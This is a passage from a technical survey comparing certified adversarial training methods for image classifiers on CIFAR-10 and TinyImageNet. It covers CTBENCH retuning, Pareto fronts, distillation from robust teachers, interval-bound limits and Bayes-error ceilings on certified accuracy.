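(1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives IBP. De Palma and colleagues call a loss "expressive" if one parameter moves it continuously between these extremes. SABR's loss is expressive too, since its box can shrink to a point or grow to the full perturbation set.

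The toy margin from the MNIST section, m(s) = 0.3 + ReLU(s + 0.2) − ReLU(s) with s in [−1, 1], shows the difference. Its true minimum is 0.3, and interval arithmetic gives −0.7. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)):

- An attack that reaches the true minimum gives a loss of 0.554.
- IBP uses the bound −0.7, so its loss is 1.103.
- SABR with λ = 0.4 and an attack that ends at s = −0.6 uses the box [−1, −0.2]. Both ReLUs output zero throughout that box, so the bound is exactly 0.3 and the loss is 0.554.
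- MTL-IBP with α = 0.01 gives 0.99 × 0.554 + 0.01 × 1.103 = 0.560.

IBP's loss is about twice the true worst-case loss, although the network is robust. The other two losses are close to the true value.

Even at a weight of 1%, the interval term can be large, because interval bounds in a deep network can be extremely loose. If the bound were −500 instead of −0.7, the interval term would add 5.0 to the loss, about nine times as much as the attack term. MTL-IBP therefore has a much stronger effect on networks with very loose bounds than on others.

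### One codebase, one architecture, one verifier

Papers on certified training often copy older methods' scores from the original publications, because rerunning everything takes a lot of computation. The verifier, time limit and tuning effort therefore differ between methods. To remove these differences, Mao and colleagues built *CTBENCH*. They implemented all the methods in one library, trained a CNN7 with each, and checked every network with interval bounds, then CROWN-IBP, then MN-BaB with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The choice of MN-BaB hardly matters, since it and OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, gave different results on only 15 of the 10,000 test images.

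While writing the library, they found two errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer by their mean and variance over a batch. A batch is the group of training images that the network processes together. First, when a batch did not fit in memory and the code processed it in parts, it used each part's statistics instead of the whole batch's, and these are poor when the parts are small. Second, when a loss had several terms, the code computed the attack and the robust loss with running averages from earlier batches, but the natural loss with the current batch's statistics, so the two terms were computed on slightly different networks.

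*CTBENCH* sets the statistics once per batch and uses them throughout, which makes it possible to mix the natural loss into every method. At 2/255, the best weight for the natural loss was 30% for SABR and 10% for MTL-IBP.

Mao and colleagues also found that settings from the literature often led to overfitting, where networks do much better on training images than on new ones. They tuned the L1 penalty, which discourages large weights, and tried training radii up to 1.5 times the test radius. SABR did best with a training radius of 3/255. The table compares the published accuracies with theirs, in per cent.

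| Method | Natural, published | Natural, retuned | Certified, published | Certified, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 | 67.49 | 52.85 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 | 67.60 | 53.97 | 57.11 |
| TAPS | 75.09 | 74.44 | 61.56 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 79.24 | 77.86 | 62.84 | 63.61 |
| STAPS | 79.76 | 77.05 | 62.98 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 78.82 | 63.24 | 64.41 |

Tuning raised the certified accuracy of IBP and CROWN-IBP by 3.14 points each, more than that of any newer method. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 10.39 points to 8.42, and its lead over CROWN-IBP from 9.27 to 7.30. About a fifth of MTL-IBP's published advantage therefore came from weak baselines.

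The order of the six methods did not change, but the top two are nearly tied in certified accuracy. Over three random seeds, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00% with a standard deviation of 0.37, and STAPS averaged 63.96% with a standard deviation of 0.27. This difference is too small to rank them, though MTL-IBP's natural accuracy is about two points higher. IBP's certified accuracy averaged 55.32%, and its gap to the top two is far larger than the variation between seeds.

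It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the corrected code and how much from tuning, because the corrections made new settings available to tune. Mao and colleagues give one example, IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3. With the published settings, their code raised certified accuracy only from 93.10% to 93.18%, and tuning then raised it to 93.80%.

### Where the extra certificates come from

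The MTL-IBP network has a natural accuracy of 78.82%, an adversarial accuracy of 67.69% and a certified accuracy of 64.41%. Of the 10,000 test images, it misclassifies 2,118, attacks succeed on another 1,113, 328 are unresolved and 6,441 are certified. The same subtraction for all six networks gives the following split, in per cent. The last column shows how many images interval bounds alone can certify.

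| Method | Misclassified | Attackable | Unresolved | Certified | Certified by intervals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 32.51 | 11.39 | 0.11 | 55.99 | 54.22 |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.40 | 10.32 | 0.17 | 57.11 | 49.92 |
| TAPS | 25.56 | 11.82 | 1.35 | 61.27 | 28.22 |
| SABR | 22.14 | 12.30 | 1.95 | 63.61 | 12.12 |
| STAPS | 22.95 | 10.96 | 1.88 | 64.21 | 0.72 |
| MTL-IBP | 21.18 | 11.13 | 3.28 | 64.41 | 0.62 |

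The share of attackable images is nearly the same for IBP and MTL-IBP, but the share of misclassified images is 11.33 percentage points lower for MTL-IBP. Its certified share is higher by most of that amount, and its unresolved share is higher by about three points. The newer methods thus gain certified accuracy mainly by classifying more images correctly.

They also depend much more on the verifier. With interval bounds alone, IBP would come first and MTL-IBP last. With CROWN-IBP bounds, the IBP and CROWN-IBP networks reach about 55% and the MTL-IBP network only 23.31%. Branch and bound can certify the MTL-IBP network's remaining 41 points because the networks still have few unstable neurons, between 1.5% and 3.4% for MTL-IBP and about 1% for IBP.

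Mao and colleagues measured how close interval bounds come to the best possible bounds on each network. At this radius, the tighter a network's interval bounds, the lower its certified accuracy. Making the intervals tight reduces a network's flexibility more than branch and bound requires.

As on MNIST, the networks fail on many of the same images. For 2,350 images, no network has a certificate; if failures were independent, the expected number would be 35. At least one network has a certificate for each of the other 7,650 images (76.5%), 12 percentage points more than the best network certifies alone. Running all six networks together would not reach 76.5%, because a user does not know the correct class and would have to decide which network to trust when they disagree.

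### Whole fronts instead of single pairs

Retuning raised CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy by 3.14 points but lowered its natural accuracy by 3.92. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs the two. Each method has settings that trade one accuracy for the other, such as α in MTL-IBP and λ in SABR, so a single published pair of accuracies depends on the settings the experimenters chose as well as the quality of the method.

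Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both accuracies and better in one. The Pareto front of a method consists of the networks that none of its other networks dominates. At 2/255 they searched for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP as follows:

1. Train networks with ten random choices of settings, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the method's own parameters.
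2. Fit a statistical model that predicts both accuracies from the settings.
3. Train the network that the model expects to enlarge the area under the front the most, add the result to the data, and repeat until 100 trials are complete.
4. Run the search three times with different random seeds and combine the results.
5. Verify the networks on the combined front with α,β-CROWN, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

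Fully verifying every trial would take too much computation, so the search used certified accuracies from interval bounds, CROWN-IBP and CROWN instead. It also required a natural accuracy of at least 60% and a certified accuracy of at least 40%, to avoid wasting trials on extreme networks.

CROWN-IBP produced the most surprising result. One of its networks matches the 57.11% certified accuracy reported in *CTBENCH*, with a natural accuracy of 77.69%, about ten points above the *CTBENCH* figure. Another reaches 60.94% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy has therefore changed with each round of tuning. The table lists the published figures, the *CTBENCH* figures and the highest certified accuracy on each of the new fronts.

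| MTL-IBP's lead over | Published | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.62 |
| CROWN-IBP | 9.27 | 7.30 | 3.67 |

The lead over CROWN-IBP has shrunk by more than half, but most of the lead over IBP remains. Tuning may not explain all of CROWN-IBP's gain. *CTBENCH* uses loss fusion, a shortcut that saves computation, whereas Kaulen and colleagues ran CROWN-IBP without it and report that the method generally does better on CIFAR-10 that way. They also restored the κ term, which later papers had dropped, and found it crucial for CROWN-IBP.

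Every network on the joint front of the four methods was trained with SABR or MTL-IBP. SABR leads where natural accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy, 64.61% compared with SABR's 64.49%. At radius 8/255, the joint front includes networks from all four methods.

Kaulen and colleagues object mainly that *CTBENCH* used a separately designed set of grid-search options for each benchmark, with up to 250 evaluations, and that it optimised certified accuracy alone, often at the expense of natural accuracy. Their MTL-IBP result supports the second objection. Their search found a network with 79.87% natural and 64.54% certified accuracy, which beats the *CTBENCH* network by about one point in natural accuracy and 0.13 points in certified accuracy. Different code does not seem to explain their gains, because when they retrained MTL-IBP with its published settings, they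 got almost the published natural accuracy and a slightly lower certified accuracy.

Their search has a weakness that particularly affects MTL-IBP. They selected networks by certified accuracy under fast, incomplete verifiers, which poorly predicts what branch and bound can prove. Across the ten MTL-IBP networks on the front, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.33, compared with 0.85 for CROWN-IBP. The MTL-IBP network from *CTBENCH* has a certified accuracy of 23.31% under CROWN-IBP bounds, so it would have missed the 40% minimum unless the tighter CROWN bounds certified many more images. One MTL-IBP network at the high-accuracy end of the front also used α = 0.001, the smallest value the search allowed. Better MTL-IBP networks may well lie outside the region they searched.

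### The weight on natural accuracy

The choice between SABR and MTL-IBP depends heavily on the weighting. Kaulen and colleagues list three networks from each front, one from each end and one from the middle.

| Method | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 81.54 | 62.82 | 144.36 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 | 64.54 | 144.41 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.10 | 64.61 | 143.71 |
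| SABR | 83.10 | 60.03 | 143.13 |
| SABR | 81.96 | 64.11 | 146.07 |
| SABR | 79.90 | 64.49 | 144.39 |

Suppose natural accuracy N has weight w and certified accuracy C has weight 1 − w, so that each network scores wN + (1 − w)C. Compare the middle networks of the two methods. SABR's has 2.09 points more natural accuracy and 0.43 points less certified accuracy. It wins if

2.09w > 0.43(1 − w), which means w > 0.17

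The other four networks do not change this threshold. An MTL-IBP network scores best below it, and a SABR network scores best above it.

The weight w can be read as the share of images that reach the classifier unmodified, with attackers altering the rest. The certificates then guarantee an average accuracy of wN + (1 − w)C. MTL-IBP gives the better guarantee only if attackers alter more than about 83% of the images.

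Kaulen and colleagues report that De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of the two accuracies (equivalent to w = 0.5), while *CTBENCH* tuned for certified accuracy alone (w = 0). SABR leads MTL-IBP by 1.66 points on the sum, even though De Palma and colleagues, who introduced MTL-IBP, chose that objective. On certified accuracy alone, MTL-IBP leads by 0.12 points.

The lead of 0.12 points is too small to be significant. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their fronts with three seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so they treat only larger differences as significant. After averaging, some networks dominated others on the same front, which means that some had been there by luck. SABR's advantage at high natural accuracy is better supported. Its middle network beats the first MTL-IBP network in the table by 0.42 points in natural accuracy and 1.29 in certified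 accuracy.

### Tuning on the test set

Both comparisons tuned their settings on the test images, so the reported accuracies are partly due to choosing settings that happened to suit those images. If a search compared 100 equally good settings whose results varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would score about 1.25 points above the average by luck alone.

Kaulen and colleagues tested the effect by repeating their search with a random 20% of the training images as a validation set and using the test set only for the final evaluation. At 2/255, the new front was worse than the old one for every method. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks do on new images. Some of the difference may come from having less training data, since holding out 10,000 images leaves only 40,000 unless one retrains on the full set afterwards.

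The inflation probably distorts a comparison less when every method gets the same number of trials than when a new method tuned over hundreds of trials is compared with a published score that came from a handful. Even the improvements in *CTBENCH* over the literature may include some inflation, although IBP's gain of 3.14 points is well beyond what seed noise would suggest.

### The time limit per image

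Verification takes more time than any other part of these studies. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the 300 training trials took about 237 hours, and verifying the ten networks on the front took 1,311 hours. With a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image, every hundred images that reach the limit take about 28 hours.

Kaulen and colleagues examined the effect of a 100-second limit. The total time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give a factor of six to seven. The fronts stayed almost unchanged, with most of the same networks at slightly lower certified accuracies.

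A limit of 100 seconds per image is enough to decide which settings are worth keeping, and the longer limit mainly raises the final score. A paper that reports a small improvement should still use the same limit as the papers it compares itself with. Kaulen and colleagues would prefer researchers to aim for networks that take little computation to verify. Kaulen has also submitted six MTL-IBP networks to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) to test verifiers on networks that are very hard to verify.

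### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

The newest improvements at this setting come from distillation, in which a student network imitates an adversarially trained teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) confirmed that such teachers are very hard to certify, using the first 500 test images where earlier estimates had used ten. The verifier certified the teacher on 1.2% of the 500 images and the student on 64.4%.

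De Palma's method, CC-Dist, builds on CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that mixes the margins before computing the loss:

L((1 − α)·m_adv + α·m_IBP)

Here m_adv denotes the margins at the attacked image, and m_IBP denotes their interval lower bounds. CC-Dist adds a penalty on the distance between the student's features (the values that enter the last layer) and the teacher's. The teacher's features come from the unmodified image. For the student, the penalty combines the features on the attacked image with interval bounds on those features.

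Over six runs, distillation raised the average natural accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and the certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap for either measure. Adding a teacher to SABR and MTL-IBP also helped, although for SABR the intervals for certified accuracy overlap. CC-Dist leaves 6.19% of the test images unresolved, nearly twice as many as the MTL-IBP network from *CTBENCH*. Part of the difference may be due to the shorter time limit of 600 seconds and different attacks, but a stronger verifier could raise certified accuracy by more for CC-Dist than for that network.

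Melis and colleagues use the teacher differently. Their loss is the MTL-IBP mixture with a new attack term, which trains the student's class probabilities on the attacked image to match the teacher's on the original. This gave the 65.08% certified accuracy from the first section, the highest of the results discussed here, with a natural accuracy of 79.21%.

Melis and colleagues also reran CC-Dist in their own setup, where it reached a certified accuracy of 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's average. Its adversarial accuracy was 69.97%, close to the original 70.62%, so the network was about as hard to attack, but the verifier could prove much less. They used a different teacher and the settings they had chosen for their own method. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap, so their rerun, like an outdated published score, may underestimate the method.

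The middle SABR network of Kaulen and colleagues, trained without a teacher, reaches 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, both within 0.4 points of CC-Dist's averages. It scores higher than the network of Melis and colleagues if natural accuracy has a weight above 0.26. The comparison favours SABR somewhat, because its figures come from a single network that a search selected using the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did not include distillation in their search, so it is unclear how much a teacher would add if both methods were tuned equally.

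## CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255: why progress has stalled

At radius 2/255, the best newer training methods certify about eight percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 test set than plain interval training (IBP), but at 8/255 they certify hardly any more. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues report a certified accuracy at 8/255 of 35.28% for IBP and 35.41% for MTL-IBP (the best newer method), a difference of 13 images out of 10,000.

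The table below shows the split calculated from their accuracies, in per cent. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation of certified accuracy over three random seeds.

| Method | Misclassified | Attackable | Unresolved | Certified | Certified, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 51.49 | 13.03 | 0.20 | 35.28 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 51.75 | 15.48 | 0.18 | 32.59 | 32.49 ± 0.18 |
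| SABR | 47.29 | 16.60 | 0.77 | 35.34 | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| TAPS | 50.04 | 14.27 | 0.44 | 35.25 | 34.89 ± 0.40 |
| STAPS | 48.51 | 15.95 | 0.43 | 35.11 | 35.32 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 45.72 | 18.26 | 0.61 | 35.41 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |

Apart from CROWN-IBP, the averages are within 0.43 points of each other, and STAPS comes first instead of MTL-IBP. Results vary about as much between seeds, so these figures do not support a ranking. Natural accuracy varies more, from 48.25% for CROWN-IBP to 54.28% for MTL-IBP.

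### More correct predictions, but no more certificates

MTL-IBP classifies 577 more unmodified images correctly than IBP but certifies only 13 more. The number of attackable images rises by 523 and the number of unresolved ones by 41. At 2/255, MTL-IBP classifies 1,133 more images correctly than IBP and certifies 842 more. So the newer methods still classify more unmodified images correctly at the larger radius, but attacks cancel out nearly all of the gain.

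A better verifier would add almost nothing to these scores, since even a perfect one could certify at most 61 more images for the MTL-IBP network. The two branch-and-bound verifiers that Mao and colleagues compared, MN-BaB and OVAL, gave different results on only nine images. Methods that need much less computation also come close. For the original MTL-IBP network, Kaulen and colleagues list a published certified accuracy of 34.64% with CROWN's linear bounds alone, compared with 35.44% after branch and bound. At 2/255, by contrast, branch and bound added about 12 points.

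The Pareto fronts of Kaulen and colleagues confirm the plateau, since all four methods contribute to the joint front at this radius and the differences between them are small. They report that IBP and CROWN-IBP do best where natural accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy is high. The eight networks in their table do not show this pattern, since the one with the highest natural accuracy, 56.06%, is a SABR network.

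Tuning again helped the older methods. One IBP network reached 50.98% natural and 35.35% certified accuracy. An MTL-IBP network with nearly the same certified accuracy (35.27%) reached 54.18% natural accuracy, a lead of 3.2 points, down from 5.8 in *CTBENCH*. CROWN-IBP gained 4.2 points in natural accuracy and 1.8 in certified accuracy over its *CTBENCH* result.

The fast verifiers that ranked MTL-IBP networks inaccurately at 2/255 rank networks much more accurately at 8/255. The rank correlation between fast and full verification was about 0.84 or higher for every method, so the search is unlikely to have missed good networks because of inaccurate ranking. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled and recommend that researchers focus on those radii.

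### Adversarial accuracy and the price of a proof

Adversarially trained networks show how much robustness is possible without a proof. With the same CNN7 architecture, PGD training gives a natural accuracy of 78.71% and an adversarial accuracy of 35.93%. The MTL-IBP network has about the same adversarial accuracy, 36.02%, but its natural accuracy is 24 points lower. EDAC, the newer adversarial method, reaches 78.95% natural accuracy and 42.48% adversarial accuracy.

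Much larger networks do far better. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of attacks. By the end of 2024, its best entries for this radius had reached about 74% to 75%. Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% that year for a network with hundreds of millions of parameters, trained partly on synthetic images.

The gap between 35.4% certified and 74% adversarial accuracy is nearly 39 points. It can be divided into three steps:

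- 0.6 points are the MTL-IBP network's own unresolved images.
- 6.5 points separate that network's adversarial accuracy from EDAC's. Both use a CNN7 and the same data, so this is roughly what training for a proof costs in robustness.
- 31.5 points separate EDAC's CNN7 from the 74% network, which has more parameters, more data and a different training procedure.

By this count, requiring a proof accounts for about a fifth of the gap. That is probably an underestimate, because this requirement may also keep certified networks from benefiting from greater size. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier evidence that enlarging networks beyond a modest size improves certified training only marginally.

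### Extra data and other architectures

Extra data has helped certified training, though less dramatically. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added up to ten million generated images to the training data. The image generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the method needs no new photographs. In each pass through the data, 70% of the images were generated.

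Some networks have a Lipschitz bound built into their design. In an ℓ∞-distance network, each neuron computes ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the largest difference between its inputs and a stored pattern w, plus a constant. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does the output. This holds at every layer, so the network's final scores also change by at most ε. Because the correct class's score may fall by ε while another class's score rises by ε, an image is certified if the correct class leads every other class by more than 2ε. Checking this takes a single evaluation of the network. SortNet generalises the design by using all the differences, sorted by size, instead of only the largest.

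| Network | Natural, original data | Certified, original data | Natural, with generated data | Certified, with generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance network | 57.34 | 34.25 | 62.02 | 37.53 |
| SortNet with dropout | 53.38 | 39.72 | 53.29 | 41.32 |
| SortNet without dropout | 56.09 | 37.44 | 54.75 | 41.78 |

The table shows the best certified accuracy in each setting, in per cent. Dropout switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) had already reported 40.39% without generated data for SortNet, a different architecture, so the plateau near 35% is specific to ReLU networks trained with interval bounds. With generated data, SortNet has about the same natural accuracy as the *CTBENCH* MTL-IBP network, and its certified accuracy is 6.4 points higher.

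However, SortNet does worse than MTL-IBP at 2/255, where it certified 56.94%, compared with 64.41% for MTL-IBP in *CTBENCH*. SortNet's certified accuracy falls by 17 points from 2/255 to 8/255, while MTL-IBP's falls by 29.

It is unclear whether generated images would help interval-trained networks as much. Altstidl and colleagues found that the gain was largest for networks that did much better on training images than on test images. Interval-trained networks at this radius show little sign of overfitting. In *CTBENCH*, all six methods did best without any penalty on large weights, and even a very small one reduced IBP's certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, generated images raised SortNet's certified accuracy from 9.20% to 17.28%.

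### Interval bounds at four times the radius

Interval bounds loosen as the radius grows, even if the network stays robust. The toy margin from the earlier sections, m(s) = 0.3 + ReLU(s + 0.2) − ReLU(s), shows this. For s in [−0.25, 0.25], interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.3 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.05, which is enough for a certificate. For a range four times as wide, [−1, 1], it gives −0.7. The true minimum is 0.3 in both cases, so the network is equally robust, but interval training constrains the weights much more at the larger radius.

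The newer methods were designed to weaken this pressure. At 2/255 they can do so almost completely, but at 8/255 the best settings in *CTBENCH* bring much of it back:

| Setting | Best at 2/255 | Best at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SABR, size of the small box (λ) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| STAPS, size of the small box (λ) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| MTL-IBP, weight of the interval loss (α) | 0.01 | 0.5 |

SABR and MTL-IBP become more like plain IBP as these values approach 1, and this similarity is part of the reason the methods get similar scores at 8/255.

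Mao and colleagues tried only values of α between 0.4 and 0.6 at this radius, so their search alone does not rule out a better value outside that range. But Kaulen and colleagues tested 20 values from 10⁻⁶ to 1, keeping the other settings as published. Their general search found networks competitive with the results.

Two measurements in *CTBENCH* also suggest that interval bounds restrict the networks. Networks trained for larger radii have much tighter intervals, which requires strong constraints on the weights. And none of the certified training methods kept more neurons active at 8/255, while adversarial training did. Still, loosening the constraints may not raise certified accuracy at this radius. At 2/255, the networks with the loosest intervals had the highest certified accuracy, but at 8/255 this relationship does not hold, and networks with similar tightness can differ considerably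 in certified accuracy.

This explanation accounts well for the low natural accuracy. It accounts for less of the low certified accuracy, because even a CNN7 trained with EDAC, which uses no interval bounds, withstands attacks on only 42.48% of the images. Removing the pressure from interval bounds would raise certified accuracy by about seven points if the network stayed the same size and trained no better than EDAC's.

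### Why training on tighter bounds gives worse networks

Training with bounds tighter than interval bounds usually gives worse results, which researchers call the paradox of certified training. Jovanović and colleagues trained networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius for a network with ordinary training. The table gives certified accuracies in per cent for small convolutional networks.

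| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory |

IBP gives the best results even though it is the loosest relaxation. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The best possible network for hBox must therefore score at least as high as the best possible network for IBP. hBox scores lower because training failed to find good weights for it.

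The first of two reasons that Jovanović and colleagues identify is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with one of two straight lines, r ≥ 0 or r ≥ z, and picks the one that leaves the smaller area. Suppose the input x lies in [−1, 1] and the network outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is a weight between −1 and 1. The true minimum is always 1. For w ≤ 0, CROWN uses r ≥ 0 and gets exactly 1. As soon as w rises above 0, it switches to r ≥ x + w, and the bound drops from 1 to w, which is almost 0. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, which does not reflect this drop.

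The second reason is the bounds' sensitivity to changes in the weights. If the first-layer weights shift by δ, each IBP bound is piecewise linear in δ, while DeepZ and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ. For three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the worst-case limit on the degree is 2 × 3² × 100³ = 18 million. Experiments on real networks also showed irregular losses in which training got stuck. Lee and colleagues had offered a related explanation in 2021, based on the smoothness of the loss. Jovanović and colleagues object that its assumptions exclude discontinuous relaxations such as CROWN and hBox.

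Jovanović and colleagues modified the relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but the changes often loosened the bounds or introduced new jumps, and no modified version beat IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns a jump into a slope. According to Mao and colleagues, intervals were still the most effective relaxation for training in 2025.

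The search by Kaulen and colleagues, which tuned how much weight CROWN-IBP gives its tighter bounds at the end of training, provides independent support. Higher weights worked better at 2/255, but values near zero were essential at 8/255, so the best CROWN-IBP networks at that radius finished training almost entirely on interval bounds.

### What interval analysis can express

Several theorems address the possibility that no weights make a network both accurate and easy to analyse. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that no ReLU network can "completely provably classify" certain one-dimensional datasets of only three points. For every such network, interval analysis fails to prove some valid robustness statement about those points. A stricter limit applies to networks with a single hidden layer, even without the completeness requirement.

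Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that any continuous function can be approximated as closely as desired by networks whose interval bounds are nearly exact. This seems to contradict the later result, but the two are compatible because an approximation can have a small error, which a complete proof does not allow.

Tighter relaxations remove some of these limits. Baader and colleagues showed in 2023 that these relaxations allow exact analysis of more functions of one variable, and that the same function can have exponentially more suitable networks. With several variables, however, the limit on max(a, b) from the first section remains.

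These theorems explain little about the plateau. They apply at every radius, yet certified accuracy rose by many points at 2/255. They also concern relaxations without branching, whereas branch and bound leaves only 0.61% of the test images unresolved for MTL-IBP. Limited expressivity could still harm training, which uses intervals without branching, but nobody has measured how much this lowers accuracy.

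### Images that no network certifies

The six networks in *CTBENCH* fail on many of the same images, as they do on MNIST and at 2/255. The table compares the counts at 8/255 with those expected if the networks failed independently.

| Networks with a certificate | Images observed | Images expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,206 | 766 |
| 1 | 679 | 2,457 |
| 2 | 487 | 3,283 |
| 3 | 388 | 2,339 |
| 4 | 387 | 937 |
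| 5 | 585 | 200 |
| 6 | 2,268 | 18 |

More than half the images (5,206) have no certificate from any network. The MTL-IBP network misclassifies only 4,572 images, so it classifies at least 634 of those 5,206 correctly. Of the uncertified images it classifies correctly, at most 61 are unresolved, and attacks succeed on the rest.

The overlap persists across architectures. On MNIST at radius 0.3, an IBP-trained CNN7 leaves 620 digits uncertified and a smaller five-layer network leaves 771. The two sets have 526 digits in common, compared with an expected 48 if the failures were independent. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty, and that training might improve if networks saw easy images first.

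A different network may still be robust on many of the 5,206 images that defeat all six methods. A network with an adversarial accuracy of 74% withstands attacks on 7,400 test images. Only 4,794 images lie outside the group of 5,206, so at least 2,606 of the 7,400 must be in it. A larger network with more training data therefore appears able to withstand attacks on about half of the group, or more, although nobody has proved its robustness on those images.

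### Ceilings from overlapping classes

Some images may be ambiguous. A blurred picture could show a cat or a dog, and no classifier can be right every time if both answers occur. The lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, used the Bayes error to calculate a ceiling of 67.49% for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. They found that the ceiling falls as the radius grows, so a limit of this kind could explain the plateau at 8/255.

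The calculation spreads each image's label evenly over its perturbation set. Where the sets of different classes overlap, labels become uncertain, so the Bayes error stays the same or increases. The formula then counts every point too close to the boundary between the blurred classes as an error, plus a share of the remaining points whose labels are uncertain.

The result depends on an estimate of how images of each class are distributed. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around every known image and adds up the bumps. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and 50,000 training images cover almost none of that space. The estimated overlap between classes therefore depends heavily on the width of the bumps.

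There is also a problem with the formula, which averages over the blurred images instead of the original ones. Suppose that a dataset has one image of each class, at positions 0 and 2.2 on a line, and that the radius is 1. A classifier that switches class at 1.1 is correct and robust at both images, so its robust accuracy is 100%. The formula gives a different answer:

1. Blurring spreads the two classes over [−1, 1] and [1.2, 3.2].
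2. Extending each class by another radius gives [−2, 2] and [0.2, 4.2], which overlap on [0.2, 2].
3. That overlap contains 40% of each blurred class, so the ceiling is 60%.

The formula effectively requires robustness around images that have already been perturbed, so its result is not a valid upper bound on certified accuracy on the original test images.

The distances between training images also give reason for doubt. Images of different classes are at least about 0.212 (54/255) apart in the ℓ∞ norm, while balls of radius 8/255 meet only if their centres are within 16/255 of each other. Zhang and Sun answer such objections by citing a relabelling study in which human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. This shows that some labels are uncertain, but Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error of the unmodified data at only about 3% to 5%, so most of the 32.51% error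 in their ceiling comes from the blurring.

Adversarial accuracy also tests the supposed ceiling. If a network is truly robust on 74% of the images at 8/255, it is also robust on them at 2/255, which would exceed the ceiling. The ceiling can hold only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples within 2/255 on more than 6% of the test images.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the approach to a weaker guarantee, which allows a small share of perturbations to change the prediction. The upper limit on accuracy under this guarantee is the same as for full robustness within a much smaller radius, so relaxing the guarantee slightly could raise the limit considerably.

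Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to classify attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy at 8/255 would level off near 90%, because some perturbations change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. The study was small, but a limit near 90% would be about 48 points above SortNet's best certified accuracy.

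## TinyImageNet and ImageNet: more classes and larger images

A CNN7 with ordinary training classifies 91.27% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 47.96% of those in TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each, a tenth as many per class as CIFAR-10. Ordinary classification errors therefore limit scores on TinyImageNet even before robustness is considered.

### TinyImageNet at radius 1/255

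The usual test allows each pixel value to change by one brightness step. Mao and colleagues got their best result with MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with the interval loss. It reached 35.97% natural accuracy, 28.49% adversarial accuracy and 27.73% certified accuracy. The table shows how the test set splits, in per cent, for each of their six certified training methods.

| Method | Misclassified | Attackable | Unresolved | Certified |
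|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 73.23 | 6.93 | 0.02 | 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.56 | 6.13 | 0.17 | 22.14 |
| SABR | 69.42 | 9.42 | 0.20 | 20.96 |
| TAPS | 71.36 | 6.93 | 0.13 | 21.58 |
| STAPS | 69.37 | 8.06 | 0.26 | 22.31 |
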